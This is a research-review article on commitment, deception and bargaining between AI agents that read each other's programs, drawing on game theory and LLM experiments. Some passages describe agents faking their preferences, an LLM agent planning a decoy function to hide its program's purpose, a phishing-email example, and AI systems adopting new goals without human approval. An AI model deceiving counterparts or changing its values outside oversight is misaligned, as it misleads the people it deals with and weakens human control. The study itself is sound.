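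Column may find it easier to prove when its program became final. If Column's owner publishes a digital fingerprint of the program before Row's program exists, Row's program cannot have influenced Column's. Row must also be able to check that Column's program will not read Row's later. To allow this, Column has to reveal at least the part of its code that handles inputs, or use remote attestation to show that no information about Row can get in.

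If Row's program already exists, Column's owner could instead make looking expensive by leaving a deposit with a third party, which would keep the money if Column read Row's program. In the press-or-hold game, a deposit worth more than half a point is enough to stop Column from looking, which makes Row hold. This works only if the third party can detect any reading. It can if Row's model runs on a server that records every query, but not if anyone can copy the code. Column does not have to rule out looking, since Row presses only if it thinks Column is more likely than not to look.

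### Followers that pretend to have other preferences

Leaders also read followers. A leader that does not know the follower's payoffs can try out strategies and see how the follower responds, but the follower can choose its responses to mislead the leader.

Suppose Row tries pressing a few times, and Column stands each time, as if standing against a press paid it 3 points instead of 1. Row concludes that it can't make Column yield, so Row holds from then on, and each gets 4 points a round. Column loses one point in each trial by standing, but afterwards gets two points a round more than it would by yielding to a press. After ten trials, it therefore takes Column five rounds to regain the points it lost.

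Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, study followers that consistently imitate someone with different preferences. In their main example, a ranger can patrol one of two conservation areas, and a poacher attacks one of them. Black-market prices change, so the poacher may be of type A or type B, each equally likely. Each cell gives the payoffs of the ranger, a type A poacher and a type B poacher, in that order:

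| | Poacher attacks area 1 | Poacher attacks area 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger patrols area 1 | 1, −1, −1 | −1, 1/3, 1 |
| Ranger patrols area 2 | −1, 3, 1 | 0.99, −1, −1 |

Against type A, the ranger should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time. The poacher then averages 0 in either area. If it breaks the tie in the ranger's favour by attacking area 1, the ranger averages 0.5. Against type B, the ranger should patrol each area half the time, and the ranger and poacher both average 0. If a type A poacher acts like type B, the ranger patrols area 1 only half the time. The poacher then averages 1 instead of 0 by attacking area 1, and the ranger's average falls from 0.5 to 0.

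The ranger can prevent this by patrolling area 1 slightly more than half the time when it thinks it faces type B, so that a real type B poacher prefers area 2. A type A poacher pretending to be type B must then attack area 2, where it averages about −1/3, so it does better to be honest. The change lowers the ranger's score against type B by only 0.005 points. Over both types, the ranger averages 0.2475, compared with 0 if it ignores the deception or uses the same odds against everyone.

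Deception can gain a follower far more than this, as Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) show in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*. In their example, the leader gets 1 if both players choose their first action and otherwise nothing. The follower always gets, say, 0.1 if it chooses its second action. If it chooses its first, it gets nothing when the leader does the same and 1 when the leader chooses its second.

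An informed leader chooses its first action 90 per cent of the time, because the follower would switch to the safe action if it did so more often. The leader averages 0.9 and the follower 0.1. If the follower acts as if the safe action paid 0.99, the leader can choose its first action only 1 per cent of the time. The follower's real average then rises to 0.99, and the leader's falls to 0.01. The smaller the true safe payoff, the larger the follower's proportional gain, with no upper limit.

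Birmpas and colleagues prove that if the leader learns only from the follower's best responses, the follower can steer it to any pair of strategies that gives the leader at least its security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself. The follower plays its part if the leader chooses the intended strategy, and otherwise responds in whatever way hurts the leader most. In the press-or-hold game, Row's security level is 4, so Column can get its favourite outcome, hold and stand. A leader with a fixed rule has the same power in a reverse Stackelberg game, so when Row learns how Column responds and adapts to it, Row in effect becomes the follower.

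A leader might notice that no real set of payoffs could produce such responses. But Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can always find false payoffs that are optimal for it in polynomial time. By accepting an arbitrarily small loss, it can also ensure that the leader's problem has only one solution.

A leader can benefit from being deceived. Gan and colleagues give an example based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, which also works with the payoffs used earlier, where each agent gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. If the follower acts as if it got 3 from mutual cooperation, the leader learns that the follower will cooperate only if the leader always does. The leader therefore commits to cooperating, and both get 2. The follower has to keep up the pretence by cooperating, even though it could get 3 by defecting.

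### Defences against a misleading follower

The ranger's solution is what Gan and colleagues call a policy, a menu that sets out in advance how the leader will treat each type of follower. A policy is incentive-compatible if no type gains by imitating another. An incentive-compatible policy always exists, and the best one gives the leader at least as much as the best single commitment against all types.

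With many possible types, even finding a policy that guarantees a reasonable fraction of the best payoff is NP-hard, with or without incentive compatibility. Finding the best policy is feasible if the number of types is small and fixed. The leader can also randomise over the entries in its menu, which sometimes raises its payoff further. Among policies that randomise in this way, the best incentive-compatible one can be found in polynomial time. All these methods assume the leader knows which types are possible and how likely each is, so they offer less protection against a follower with unforeseen preferences.

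Row can defend itself against a program that stands during trials but would yield later by reading the follower's program instead of only studying its responses. This does not help if the program really will stand against every press. Column's owner may prefer to yield, but Row is playing against the program, so the pretended preferences have become a commitment.

### When both sides gain from privacy

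An agent may also have secrets that its partner does not want to learn. In the start-up example of Kovařík and colleagues, cheap simulation ruins the venture because a partner can use it to learn the other's password and steal the money. Stealing raises the thief's payoff from 100 to 200, so both partners would prefer simulation to cost more than 100 points.

Kovařík and colleagues (2024) add such a password to the game in which Alice can trust Bob's robot fully, partially or not at all. They also let Bob refuse to play. If Alice can predict the robot's exact actions, Bob refuses, which leaves both worse off than if Alice had walked out. If she can learn only the probability of each action, the password stays secret, and there is an equilibrium in which both profit.

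Privacy can also prevent quarrels. In the Copenhagen experiment, pairs earned 92.4 points together when B visibly did not look, compared with 83.5 when B always saw A's demand. B gained 11.7 points from not looking and A lost 2.8, so B could have given A 5 points in return for being allowed not to look, and both would have been better off.

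## Do agents that can read each other race to commit, and can the race be avoided?

Refusing to read Row's program protects Column only if Row knows about the refusal. Column could also commit before reading anything, so that Row's program cannot influence its choice. But Row can do the same, and if both commit without reading each other's programs, their commitments may clash. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argued that advanced AI agents might have strong reasons to commit this way, with disastrous results. Kokotajlo described the claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and was not certain that the problem is big.

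### Why agents might commit too early

The argument concerns agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards because they give in to a credible threat whenever resisting would be worse, even if the other side made the threat purely to exploit them, and bullies because they threaten others whenever they expect them to yield without retaliating.

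When agents can read each other, the first to commit can largely control what the others do in Chicken, in dividing a resource, or in a game with several equilibria.

"First" again refers to what each agent has learned when it commits, not to clock time. If agent A predicts on Monday what agent B will demand on Wednesday and adapts to it, B is first even though it acts two days later.

Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it learns what the other has committed to. Thinking about the game can also reveal what the other agent is likely to do, so each has a reason to commit before thinking much. Kokotajlo observes that the agents would do better collectively if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing earlier.

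Commitments made in ignorance may be incompatible. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that rewrite themselves to punish bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying. One objects to anyone who demands more than they would get under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

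These standards can differ considerably. Suppose A and B divide 10 units, of which B can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.67 and B 3.33, so each gets two thirds of the most it could get. If A follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, their claims total 11.67 units, and each classifies the other as a bully.

### Dividing 10

A smaller example shows how often such clashes might happen. Two agents divide 10 points. Each can commit to demanding 7 without reading the other, or wait and read what the other has done. An agent that waits and sees that the other has demanded 7 accepts the remaining 3. If both wait, they split the points evenly, and if both commit, they get nothing.

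| | Other commits | Other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 0, 0 | 7, 3 |
| Agent waits | 3, 7 | 5, 5 |

If the other agent commits with probability *q*, committing averages 7(1 − *q*) and waiting averages 3*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 2*q*. The two are equal when *q* is 2/5. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent therefore commits 40 per cent of the time, and both commit 16 per cent of the time. Each averages 4.2, although both would get 5 if neither could commit.

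There are also two equilibria in which one agent always commits and the other always waits. These avoid collisions, but the agents need some way to settle who commits.

Larger demands make the race worse. If a committed agent demands *d* points and leaves the rest, each agent commits with probability (*d* − 5)/5 in the symmetric equilibrium:

| Demand | Each agent commits | They collide | Each averages |
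|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |

The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda for research on safe Pareto improvements gives an example that resembles the top row. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has.

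These figures assume that each agent correctly judges how likely the other is to commit. An agent that puts this chance below 40 per cent expects to do best by demanding 7. If both agents put it that low, both demand 7 and they collide every time. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni considers dropping the assumption of equilibrium one of the most important starting points for a theory of bargaining between AI agents.

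### How strong are the assumptions?

The argument assumes that agents yield to any commitment they discover. But people often refuse to yield, as many did in the Copenhagen bargaining experiment when the other player demanded most of the points.

An agent can deter the other from committing by refusing only some of the time. Suppose a waiting agent refuses 30 per cent of demands for 7, leaving both agents with nothing each time. Committing against it then averages 4.9, less than the 5 the other agent would get by waiting. This policy lowers the waiting agent's average against an opponent that has already committed from 3 to 2.1.

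A policy of refusing threats deters only opponents that learn of it before they commit. A comment under the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda points out that a threatener may have expected a different policy when it made its commitment. So an agent that relies on refusing also has a reason to commit early.

The race also requires binding commitments. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to make these more easily than people do, because an AI system can alter its own code. This is doubtful for current agents, since an owner can usually replace a program even after others have read it.

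Agents might try to limit the damage with an escape clause. An agent could demand 7 but accept 3 if it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. If two agents with this clause split the points evenly, the choice between an unconditional demand and one with the clause has the same payoffs as the choice between committing and waiting. The agents still make unconditional demands 40 per cent of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AI systems might reject such a clause for fear that others would exploit it.

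In DiGiovanni's model, agents can commit in stages. An agent might first commit never to accept less than half, then settle the rest of its policy once it has learned more. Two agents that did this could still split the 10 points evenly. But an agent with such a minimum would get nothing if it met one that had already committed to demanding 7.

Kokotajlo's remaining assumption is that agents care little about reputation. Suppose two agents expect to meet again, and both wait as long as neither has ever committed. If one commits, the other commits in every later meeting and the first agent yields. The first agent gains 2 points once and loses 2 in each later meeting, so waiting is at least as good if the agents expect at least one more meeting on average.

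Repeated play does not always protect against exploitation. An outcome where one agent takes 7 in every meeting and the other accepts 3 is also an equilibrium. Kokotajlo adds that some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against, or may not believe they live among other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. DiGiovanni's model has only two agents and does not include reputation.

The argument is therefore strongest for rare, high-stakes encounters between agents that can commit before they can verify what others have done. It is weaker for shopping agents that deal with the same sellers every day and whose owners can replace them.

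### Choosing a policy before learning anything

One proposed remedy is to build updateless agents, which follow the policy that looked best before they learned anything. They can still respond to new information, but only in ways that looked worthwhile from the start.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin illustrate this in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) with a game of Chicken in which a predictor moves first. Alice sees its move before choosing her own, but the predictor has already predicted how she will respond. She gets 0 if she drives straight and it swerves, −1 if she swerves and it drives straight, and −10 if they crash.

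If Alice makes the best response to what she sees, she swerves when the predictor drives straight. The predictor foresees this and drives straight, so she gets −1. If her policy is instead to drive straight whatever the predictor does, the predictor swerves and she gets 0, which makes her the leader even though she moves second.

Alice's best policy depends on what kinds of predictor she might meet. Some might drive straight whatever her policy is. If she meets one of these with probability *p*, always driving straight averages −10*p*, while swerving whenever the predictor drives straight gets her −1. An updateless Alice should therefore choose the swerving policy if *p* is above 10 per cent.

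Updatelessness protects Alice from a predictor that adapts to her, but two updateless agents with mistaken beliefs can still make incompatible demands. In the divide-10 game, if each initially thinks the other is less than 40 per cent likely to commit, both demand 7, and neither changes its demand when it learns of the other's.

In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the idea that updateless agents fear information. He says such an agent responds to what it learns in the way its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant.

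Martín Soto, who wrote the post, agrees that updateless agents can learn, but thinks it is difficult to decide which actions should depend on which information. An agent that responds to more information can adapt to more situations, but others also have more ways to manipulate it. No rule settles this tradeoff for every set of initial beliefs, so agents with different beliefs may choose policies that conflict.

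One participant suggests a compromise where agents ignore their observations when choosing a policy but make full use of their own calculations. They would then have no reason to avoid thinking. Soto replies that this works only if other agents also give up the possible gains from exploiting those who think further, and he doubts that they all will.

Soto also questions whether greater intelligence would solve the problem. Beating a human at Go gets easier as an agent becomes more capable, but beating a copy of itself does not. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy, since more capable agents can find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to gain at each other's expense. Cooperation might still prevail, but Soto treats this as an additional assumption that needs its own support.

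### Revising a commitment after discovering something new

An agent that commits early may also have overlooked some possibility entirely. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* notes that an updateless agent in some senses does not learn. Macé and colleagues propose open-minded updatelessness, in which an agent reconsiders its policy when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never thought of. The agent works out what probability it should have given that possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best on that basis.

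Suppose Alice has never considered that a predictor might drive straight whatever her policy is. She plans to drive straight regardless, and then sees the predictor drive straight, which makes her think of the possibility she had missed. If she decides that she should have given it a probability of one half, her original policy averages −5 while swerving gets her −1, so she swerves.

An ordinary predictor can exploit Alice's open-mindedness by driving straight, knowing that this will make her think of the other kind of predictor and swerve. She then gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got by never reconsidering.

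A closed-minded Alice avoids this, but she crashes into every predictor that always drives straight. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both avoid exploitation and follow the policy that looks best under its revised beliefs. They consider a compromise in which the agent revises its policy only if the revision would not make it exploitable. Under this compromise, Alice cannot revise her policy, so she still crashes. They prefer to let her revise it and accept some exploitation.

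Macé and colleagues suggest that an open-minded agent might later choose to become closed-minded if a fixed policy is easier for other agents to simulate and is therefore a more effective commitment. The pressure to commit early would then return.

Soto argues that open-minded agents still face the basic trade-off between learning and resisting manipulation. A participant in the same discussion replies that an open-minded agent can stop revising if it knows a specific reason why revision would harm it, and that it would be arbitrary to assume harm without knowing such a reason.

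### Could more capable agents solve the problem?

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents don't need to rush. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) An agent can keep thinking about what to demand, provided it commits before it simulates the other agent and before it has used so much computing power in deciding that others can no longer simulate it.

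Both agents would then choose their demands without seeing the other's. Each would commit to a limited punishment, to avoid disaster if the demands overlap. In the post's example, two agents each demand 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point that its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent.

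Without the further punishment, an agent could demand 70 per cent at no risk. It would get 70 per cent against an agent that asked for only 30, and still get 49 against one that asked for 51.

With the further punishment, an agent that demands too much gets less. Under the post's rule, an agent facing a demand for 51 per cent gets 49 if it demands 49, 48 if it demands 50 and 47 if it demands 51. The punishment grows quickly as the demands overlap more. Two demands for 60 per cent leave each agent with 20, and two demands for 70 leave both with nothing. The rule therefore works well if the agents already have similar ideas of a fair division, but the pair that each demanded 7 out of 10 would still get nothing.

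The argument also requires an agent to decide what to demand without accidentally working out what the other will do. The post's author recognised this difficulty a day later, but still gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working. In DiGiovanni's model, an agent can block information about the other's commitments until it is ready to make its own. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, because the other agent might do the same.

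Three days later, the author found a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose an agent usually refuses unfair demands, but makes an exception for agents that committed to an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. In the divide-10 game, an agent that yields in this case gets 3 instead of nothing. Yielding does not encourage more ultimatums, because the exception covers only agents that did not know about it. Agents therefore have a reason to adopt the exception. But then an agent that commits blindly to an ultimatum wins, and the race to commit may return.

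A commenter offers a different reason to expect fair outcomes. In this view, refusing an ultimatum punishes the earlier decision to make it, even if the agent presenting it can no longer withdraw it. If agents often disguised unfair demands as blind commitments, others would learn to refuse all such commitments. The author thought this might be a better account than the original, but became less certain that races end fairly. They still thought limited punishment could stop a small overlap from escalating.

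### Making collisions less costly

Agents could also keep their demands and agree to make any clash between those demands less harmful. Such an agreement can be a safe Pareto improvement, an idea Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced in 2022. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that sometimes leaves someone better off and never leaves anyone worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The agents do not have to agree on what is fair or on who would have won.

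*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants that schedule a meeting for their owners. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting does not happen and both owners get nothing. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each.

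Each owner may expect the other's assistant to give in, and so submit a program that always picks that owner's favourite slot. The programs then pick different slots. To avoid this, each owner can wrap the original program in one that renegotiates. The new program first checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If so, it works out what the two original programs would do. If those would pick different slots, and both new programs propose the same improvement, such as slot 3, they both pick it. Otherwise, each does what its original program would have done.

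DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each player expects to do at least as well with some renegotiating program as without one. The players must submit their programs independently, and each program must be able to read the other and recognise whether it renegotiates. Each player must be certain that the other will not punish renegotiation. If the programs do not agree on an improvement, the other program must respond as it would have to the player's original program.

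The players may still disagree about which improvement to adopt. Each program can therefore specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which may depend on the other program, and a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Under further conditions, this guarantees each player at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In the scheduling game, the guaranteed payoff is 1 for each player. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a summary of the work, describes the guarantee as each player's least preferred trade.

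This guarantee requires each player to be certain that the other will not respond to the fallback by withdrawing offers it would otherwise have made. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this reasonable because the fallback never raises the other player's payoff above what it would have got anyway or its own worst efficient payoff, whichever is larger. They also show that players cannot always count on getting more than the guarantee.

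The size of the guarantee depends on the game. If the only ways to divide the 10 points are 7 and 3, 5 and 5, or 3 and 7, each agent is guaranteed at least 3. If an efficient division could give one agent all 10, the guarantee would be zero.

### When a safety net encourages larger demands

Suppose the agents in the divide-10 game agree that each will get 3 points from a collision instead of nothing. If they still commit 40 per cent of the time, each averages 4.68 points instead of 4.2. But committing now gives an agent the same as waiting if the other agent commits, and 2 points more if the other waits. If both agents therefore always commit, each gets only 3. The agreement helps for any fixed pair of strategies, but it can leave both agents worse off if they change their strategies in response.

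The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this danger and compares two conditions that agents might impose on one another. Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other agent did not take part in the agreement. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands as it would if it had known in advance that the other would not take part.

The two conditions can lead to very different results. Agents that always commit satisfy participation independence, because they would make the same demands of an agent that stayed out. But they violate foreknowledge independence, because they would have committed only 40 per cent of the time if they had known there would be no safety net. In this example, foreknowledge independence raises each agent's average from 3 to 4.68. The agenda leaves open whether agents would need to impose this condition.

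Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid the problem by changing all the payoffs in proportion, which preserves each player's incentives. In their version of Chicken, both players get −9 if they crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 can also concede, which gives 8 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, so player 2 would never choose this on its own.

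The players agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" and let the combination determine what they do. If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 transfers 3 points to player 2, so player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets 3. If both write "dare", they randomise between crashing and swerving so that each averages −2.

Each payoff in the game is now half its old value plus 2.5. No payoff is lower, and neither player has more reason to dare than before. In experiments on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made such improvements substantially larger and more frequent.

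The two agents in the divide-10 game cannot do this on their own. Their 7–3 and 5–5 splits already use all the points, so those payoffs cannot rise. If a proportional change leaves an agent's payoffs of 7 and 5 the same, it also leaves all its other payoffs the same.

The agents could make up for the points they lose to collisions with an outsider's help, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld show for almost every game in which the total payoff can vary. Suppose the agents sell an outsider the right to collect all 10 points whenever their demands collide. Since this happens 16 per cent of the time, the right is worth 1.6 points, and each agent receives 0.8 in advance. They still get nothing more when their demands collide, so they commit as often as before. Each now averages 5 points, as much as without the race. However, the buyer has to estimate the odds of a collision correctly and trust the agents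 not to conspire to avoid collisions after the sale.

### What remains unsettled

In its agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk also asks whether the results of DiGiovanni and colleagues hold if agents do not commit simultaneously. Unpublished work suggests that the core argument does not need simultaneous commitment, but the Center has not yet checked this precisely. An agent that broadcasts its commitment first might influence whether the other agrees to a safe Pareto improvement.

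The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation is also uncertain. An agent might bargain harder against any opponent that uses safe Pareto improvements, without examining the details of its program. The agenda also finds that one published procedure offers the fallback to any opponent that uses the same general kind of program, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this weakness, but the Center has not formally confirmed that it does.

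Each agent must also be able to verify what the other's program would have done in other circumstances. Otherwise, it cannot tell whether the other raised its demands because of the safety net. Such verification may be difficult for agents built on large neural networks.

Surrogate goals might avoid some of these requirements. An owner gives an agent a new goal, such as preventing some otherwise harmless event, in the hope that extorters will threaten that goal instead of the original one. Carrying out such a threat does not harm what the owner originally cared about. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), the agent responds the same way to threats against either goal, so the extorter loses nothing by switching. The extorter must be able to trust that the agent responds this way.

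The Center thinks surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. Early decisions by developers could therefore rule out surrogate goals. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult any humans.

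## How do language-model agents act when their strategies are visible?

The theory assumes that players read programs correctly, work out their best response and notice when a commitment would benefit them. Language models may fail at any of these. Researchers can test this directly because a language model can read a rival's program and write a new one in reply, unlike the hand-written programs that Duclaux and colleagues simulated. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested how well models understand strategies written as code, then had a model write programs for a rival to read.

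### How well models read a strategy

The reading test used 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Models might recognise famous strategies by name, so the researchers also tried versions without comments or class names, and versions in which random strings replaced almost every name.

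The best of the twelve models, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time without class names and 84 per cent with random strings. Some weaker models did well only if they reasoned step by step, which raised Mistral Small's score on the original code from 40 to 80 per cent. Programs that choose at random were harder to judge than the rest.

A leader would keep most of its advantage if followers made errors at o4-mini's rate. In the press-or-hold game, if a trusting Column misread 12 per cent of programs at random, Row would average 4.76 by pressing and 4.24 by holding. Real errors may be less random. If a model misreads the same program every time, Row's owner can try several pressing programs and publish one the model understands. But it is also easier to predict how a program treats a constant cooperator than how it treats a program that reads it.

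### Writing programs for a rival to read

In the main experiment, two agents built on Kimi-K2, a Chinese model from 2025, met ten times. At each meeting, each agent wrote a strategy in words and turned it into a Python program, and the programs then played ten rounds of a game. Each program received the other's current code during play, but while writing, the agents saw only the opponent's code from the previous meeting and the history of play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each series of meetings ten times.

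One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns one point for any coin, but if it is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points, so cooperating means leaving those coins.

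Each agent had one of three objectives:

| Objective | Instructions | What its programs typically did |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff | Maximise its score | Mixed defence with attempts at exploitation |
| Cooperative | Maximise its score as cooperatively as possible, but defend itself if necessary | Countered the opponent's last program, and sometimes copied from it |
| Deceptive | Maximise its score, and consider misleading the opponent where that helped | Tried to exploit weaknesses in the opponent's last program, and sometimes tried to mislead |

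The last column rests on the judgement of another model, GPT-4o, which classified the programs.

All three types generally scored best against cooperative agents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report that the other two types moderately exploited cooperative agents, but the deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. The researchers report no comparison with agents whose code was hidden, so these results do not show how much seeing the code mattered.

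One deceptive agent in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent's last program chose its target coin by a fixed rule. It planned to write a program that would predict the opponent's next step and pick the best reply, and to hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule for chasing coins. The finished program did predict the opponent's step, which put the opponent in the position of a player who has to show a coin first in matching pennies. But it contained no decoy, so a reader could have seen exactly what it was doing.

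The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma offers much more to a leader. Suppose the leader's program defects in six of the ten rounds if the other program's code always cooperates, and in every round otherwise. The other agent gets 12 points by always cooperating and at most 10 by doing anything else, so its best response is to always cooperate. The leader then gets 42 points, compared with 30 for each agent if both always cooperate.

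The experiment met some of the conditions such a leader needs. The code was visible, both agents knew this, and a program could not change during its ten rounds. But neither agent wrote first, and both could write a new program for the next meeting. The agents also did not move towards this kind of threat. Their programs used the opponent's code most at the first meeting and much less later. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat, which responds to the opponent's moves. A threat written into the code has no effect on a program that does not read that code, and the opposing agent sees the threat only after the ten rounds.

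In effect, each agent did follow the other's program, but one meeting late. GPT-4o judged only 9.9 per cent of the later programs to be unrelated to what the opponent had done at the previous meeting.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which types of agent would spread if successful types became more common. In the Coin Game, agents told to maximise their payoff took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. These labels describe the agents' instructions, so a population of "deceptive" agents does not necessarily defect more often.

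In a smaller test, two agents built on DeepSeek-V3 separately wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar code. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the round before. This is weak evidence that reading code produced the cooperation, because the instructions also recommended opening cooperatively and suggested tit for tat as a fallback. Two programs that followed that advice and ignored each other's code would have cooperated throughout.

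### Replying to a program that stays fixed

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had agents take turns writing programs. While one agent's program stayed fixed, o4-mini read it and wrote a program for the other agent. The model revised the new program several times, using error messages if the code crashed and a record of the moves and scores if it ran, before the agents swapped roles. The finished programs did not read each other, and depended on each other only because o4-mini had read one agent's code while writing the other's.

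The experiment tests how well a model follows. At every turn, one agent's program was already fixed and visible to the other, as a leader's would be. But the program stayed fixed only until its owner's next turn, and the method did not choose it for the response it would bring about. A leader also had no advantage to gain, because both agents wanted the same outcomes.

The hardest of the three small games was the Climbing Game, in which both agents receive the payoff shown:

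| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First agent plays B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| First agent plays C | 0 | 6 | 5 |

In the Climbing Game, the agents immediately reached the best outcome, 11 each, and they solved the other two games within one revision. But their success in the Climbing Game may have had little to do with reading each other's programs. If one agent's program plays B, the other's best response is also B, so two agents that only best-responded would stay at 7. A model that sees the payoff table can instead pick the largest payoff and assume its partner will do the same.

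The agents did worse in a game where they had to walk across a grid and work together to collect each piece of food. Some attempts came close to the best known score, but average scores varied widely and fell towards the end. Lin and colleagues kept the pair of programs with the highest joint score, which came from the sixteenth revision. They acknowledge that the method is not yet stable.

### A framework for leaders that send messages

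*LLM-Stackelberg Games* (Zhu, 2025) presents a framework but no experimental data. The leader chooses a prompt, and its language model turns the prompt into a message. The follower reads the message, chooses a prompt for its own model and acts on the result. In equilibrium, each side's prompt is the best it could have chosen. If the leader does not know how the follower's model responds, it guesses, and adjusts the guess until its predictions match the follower's actual behaviour as closely as possible.

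In Zhu's worked example, an attacker's model writes a phishing email to a professor with a grant deadline. Zhu assumes, without measurements, that the model produces one particular email 94 per cent of the time and that the professor's model clicks on the link in it 27 per cent of the time. Multiplying these gives the attack a success rate of about 25 per cent.

The attacker moves first and cannot recall an email once the professor has read it, but its advantage depends on the professor not seeing the prompt behind the email. A professor who could read the prompt would not click. In the press-or-hold game, by contrast, Row gains only because Column understands its program. The framework can describe both cases, so a first mover that succeeds in this kind of experiment might have done so through commitment or through deception.

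### Contracts, mediators and strategies in plain language

Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini all date from 2025. Two studies from 2026 test newer models, though neither has them write programs to bind themselves.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six models, including models from Google's Gemini 3 family, in four games where individual incentives work against cooperation. When the models played once and had no way to commit, they all defected every time. The researchers then added four arrangements that can support cooperation: repeated play, a record of each player's past behaviour, a mediator and contracts.

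A mediator publishes in advance how it will act for any player that delegates its decision. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, the mediator might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. If one player delegates, the other then gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by not delegating. Contracts let the players agree on payments that depend on what each player does.

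Mediators and contracts produced the most cooperation among capable models. Both provide an irrevocable commitment that is visible to everyone. The models used these commitments and usually gave their own payoffs as at least part of the reason for their choices. Cooperation also became more common in simulated populations where successful models spread. These results suggest that current models can respond sensibly to a commitment when the rules of the game provide one.

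The commitments in this study did not make either player a leader. One of the games shows what a test of leadership could look like. An investor decides whether to invest, and a partner decides whether to share the returns:

| | Partner shares | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Investor invests | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| Investor declines | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

When both choose simultaneously, the partner keeps whatever it can, so the investor declines and each gets 4 points. If the partner could visibly bind itself to share, the investor would invest and each would get 10, so a model in the partner's position would gain 6 points by committing first. Tewolde and colleagues compared arrangements that test whether models join a common scheme, not whether a model would see this opportunity by itself.

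In the tournament Glass ran in August 2026, the strategies were short plain-language documents. One player, the dictator, had 60 units and could either split them equally or keep them all. A language model read both players' documents and applied the dictator's strategy to the recipient. The recipient was in the position of a leader because its strategy was fixed and visible, and the dictator's decision could depend on it.

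Each of nine strategies played against all nine, including a copy of itself, as both dictator and recipient. A recipient whose document committed it to sharing with anyone who would share with it got half from eight of the nine dictators. A recipient whose document called for taking everything got a share from only one dictator, which shared with everyone. Conditional strategies also led the overall ranking. When two conditional strategies each depended on what the other would do, the model chose to share.

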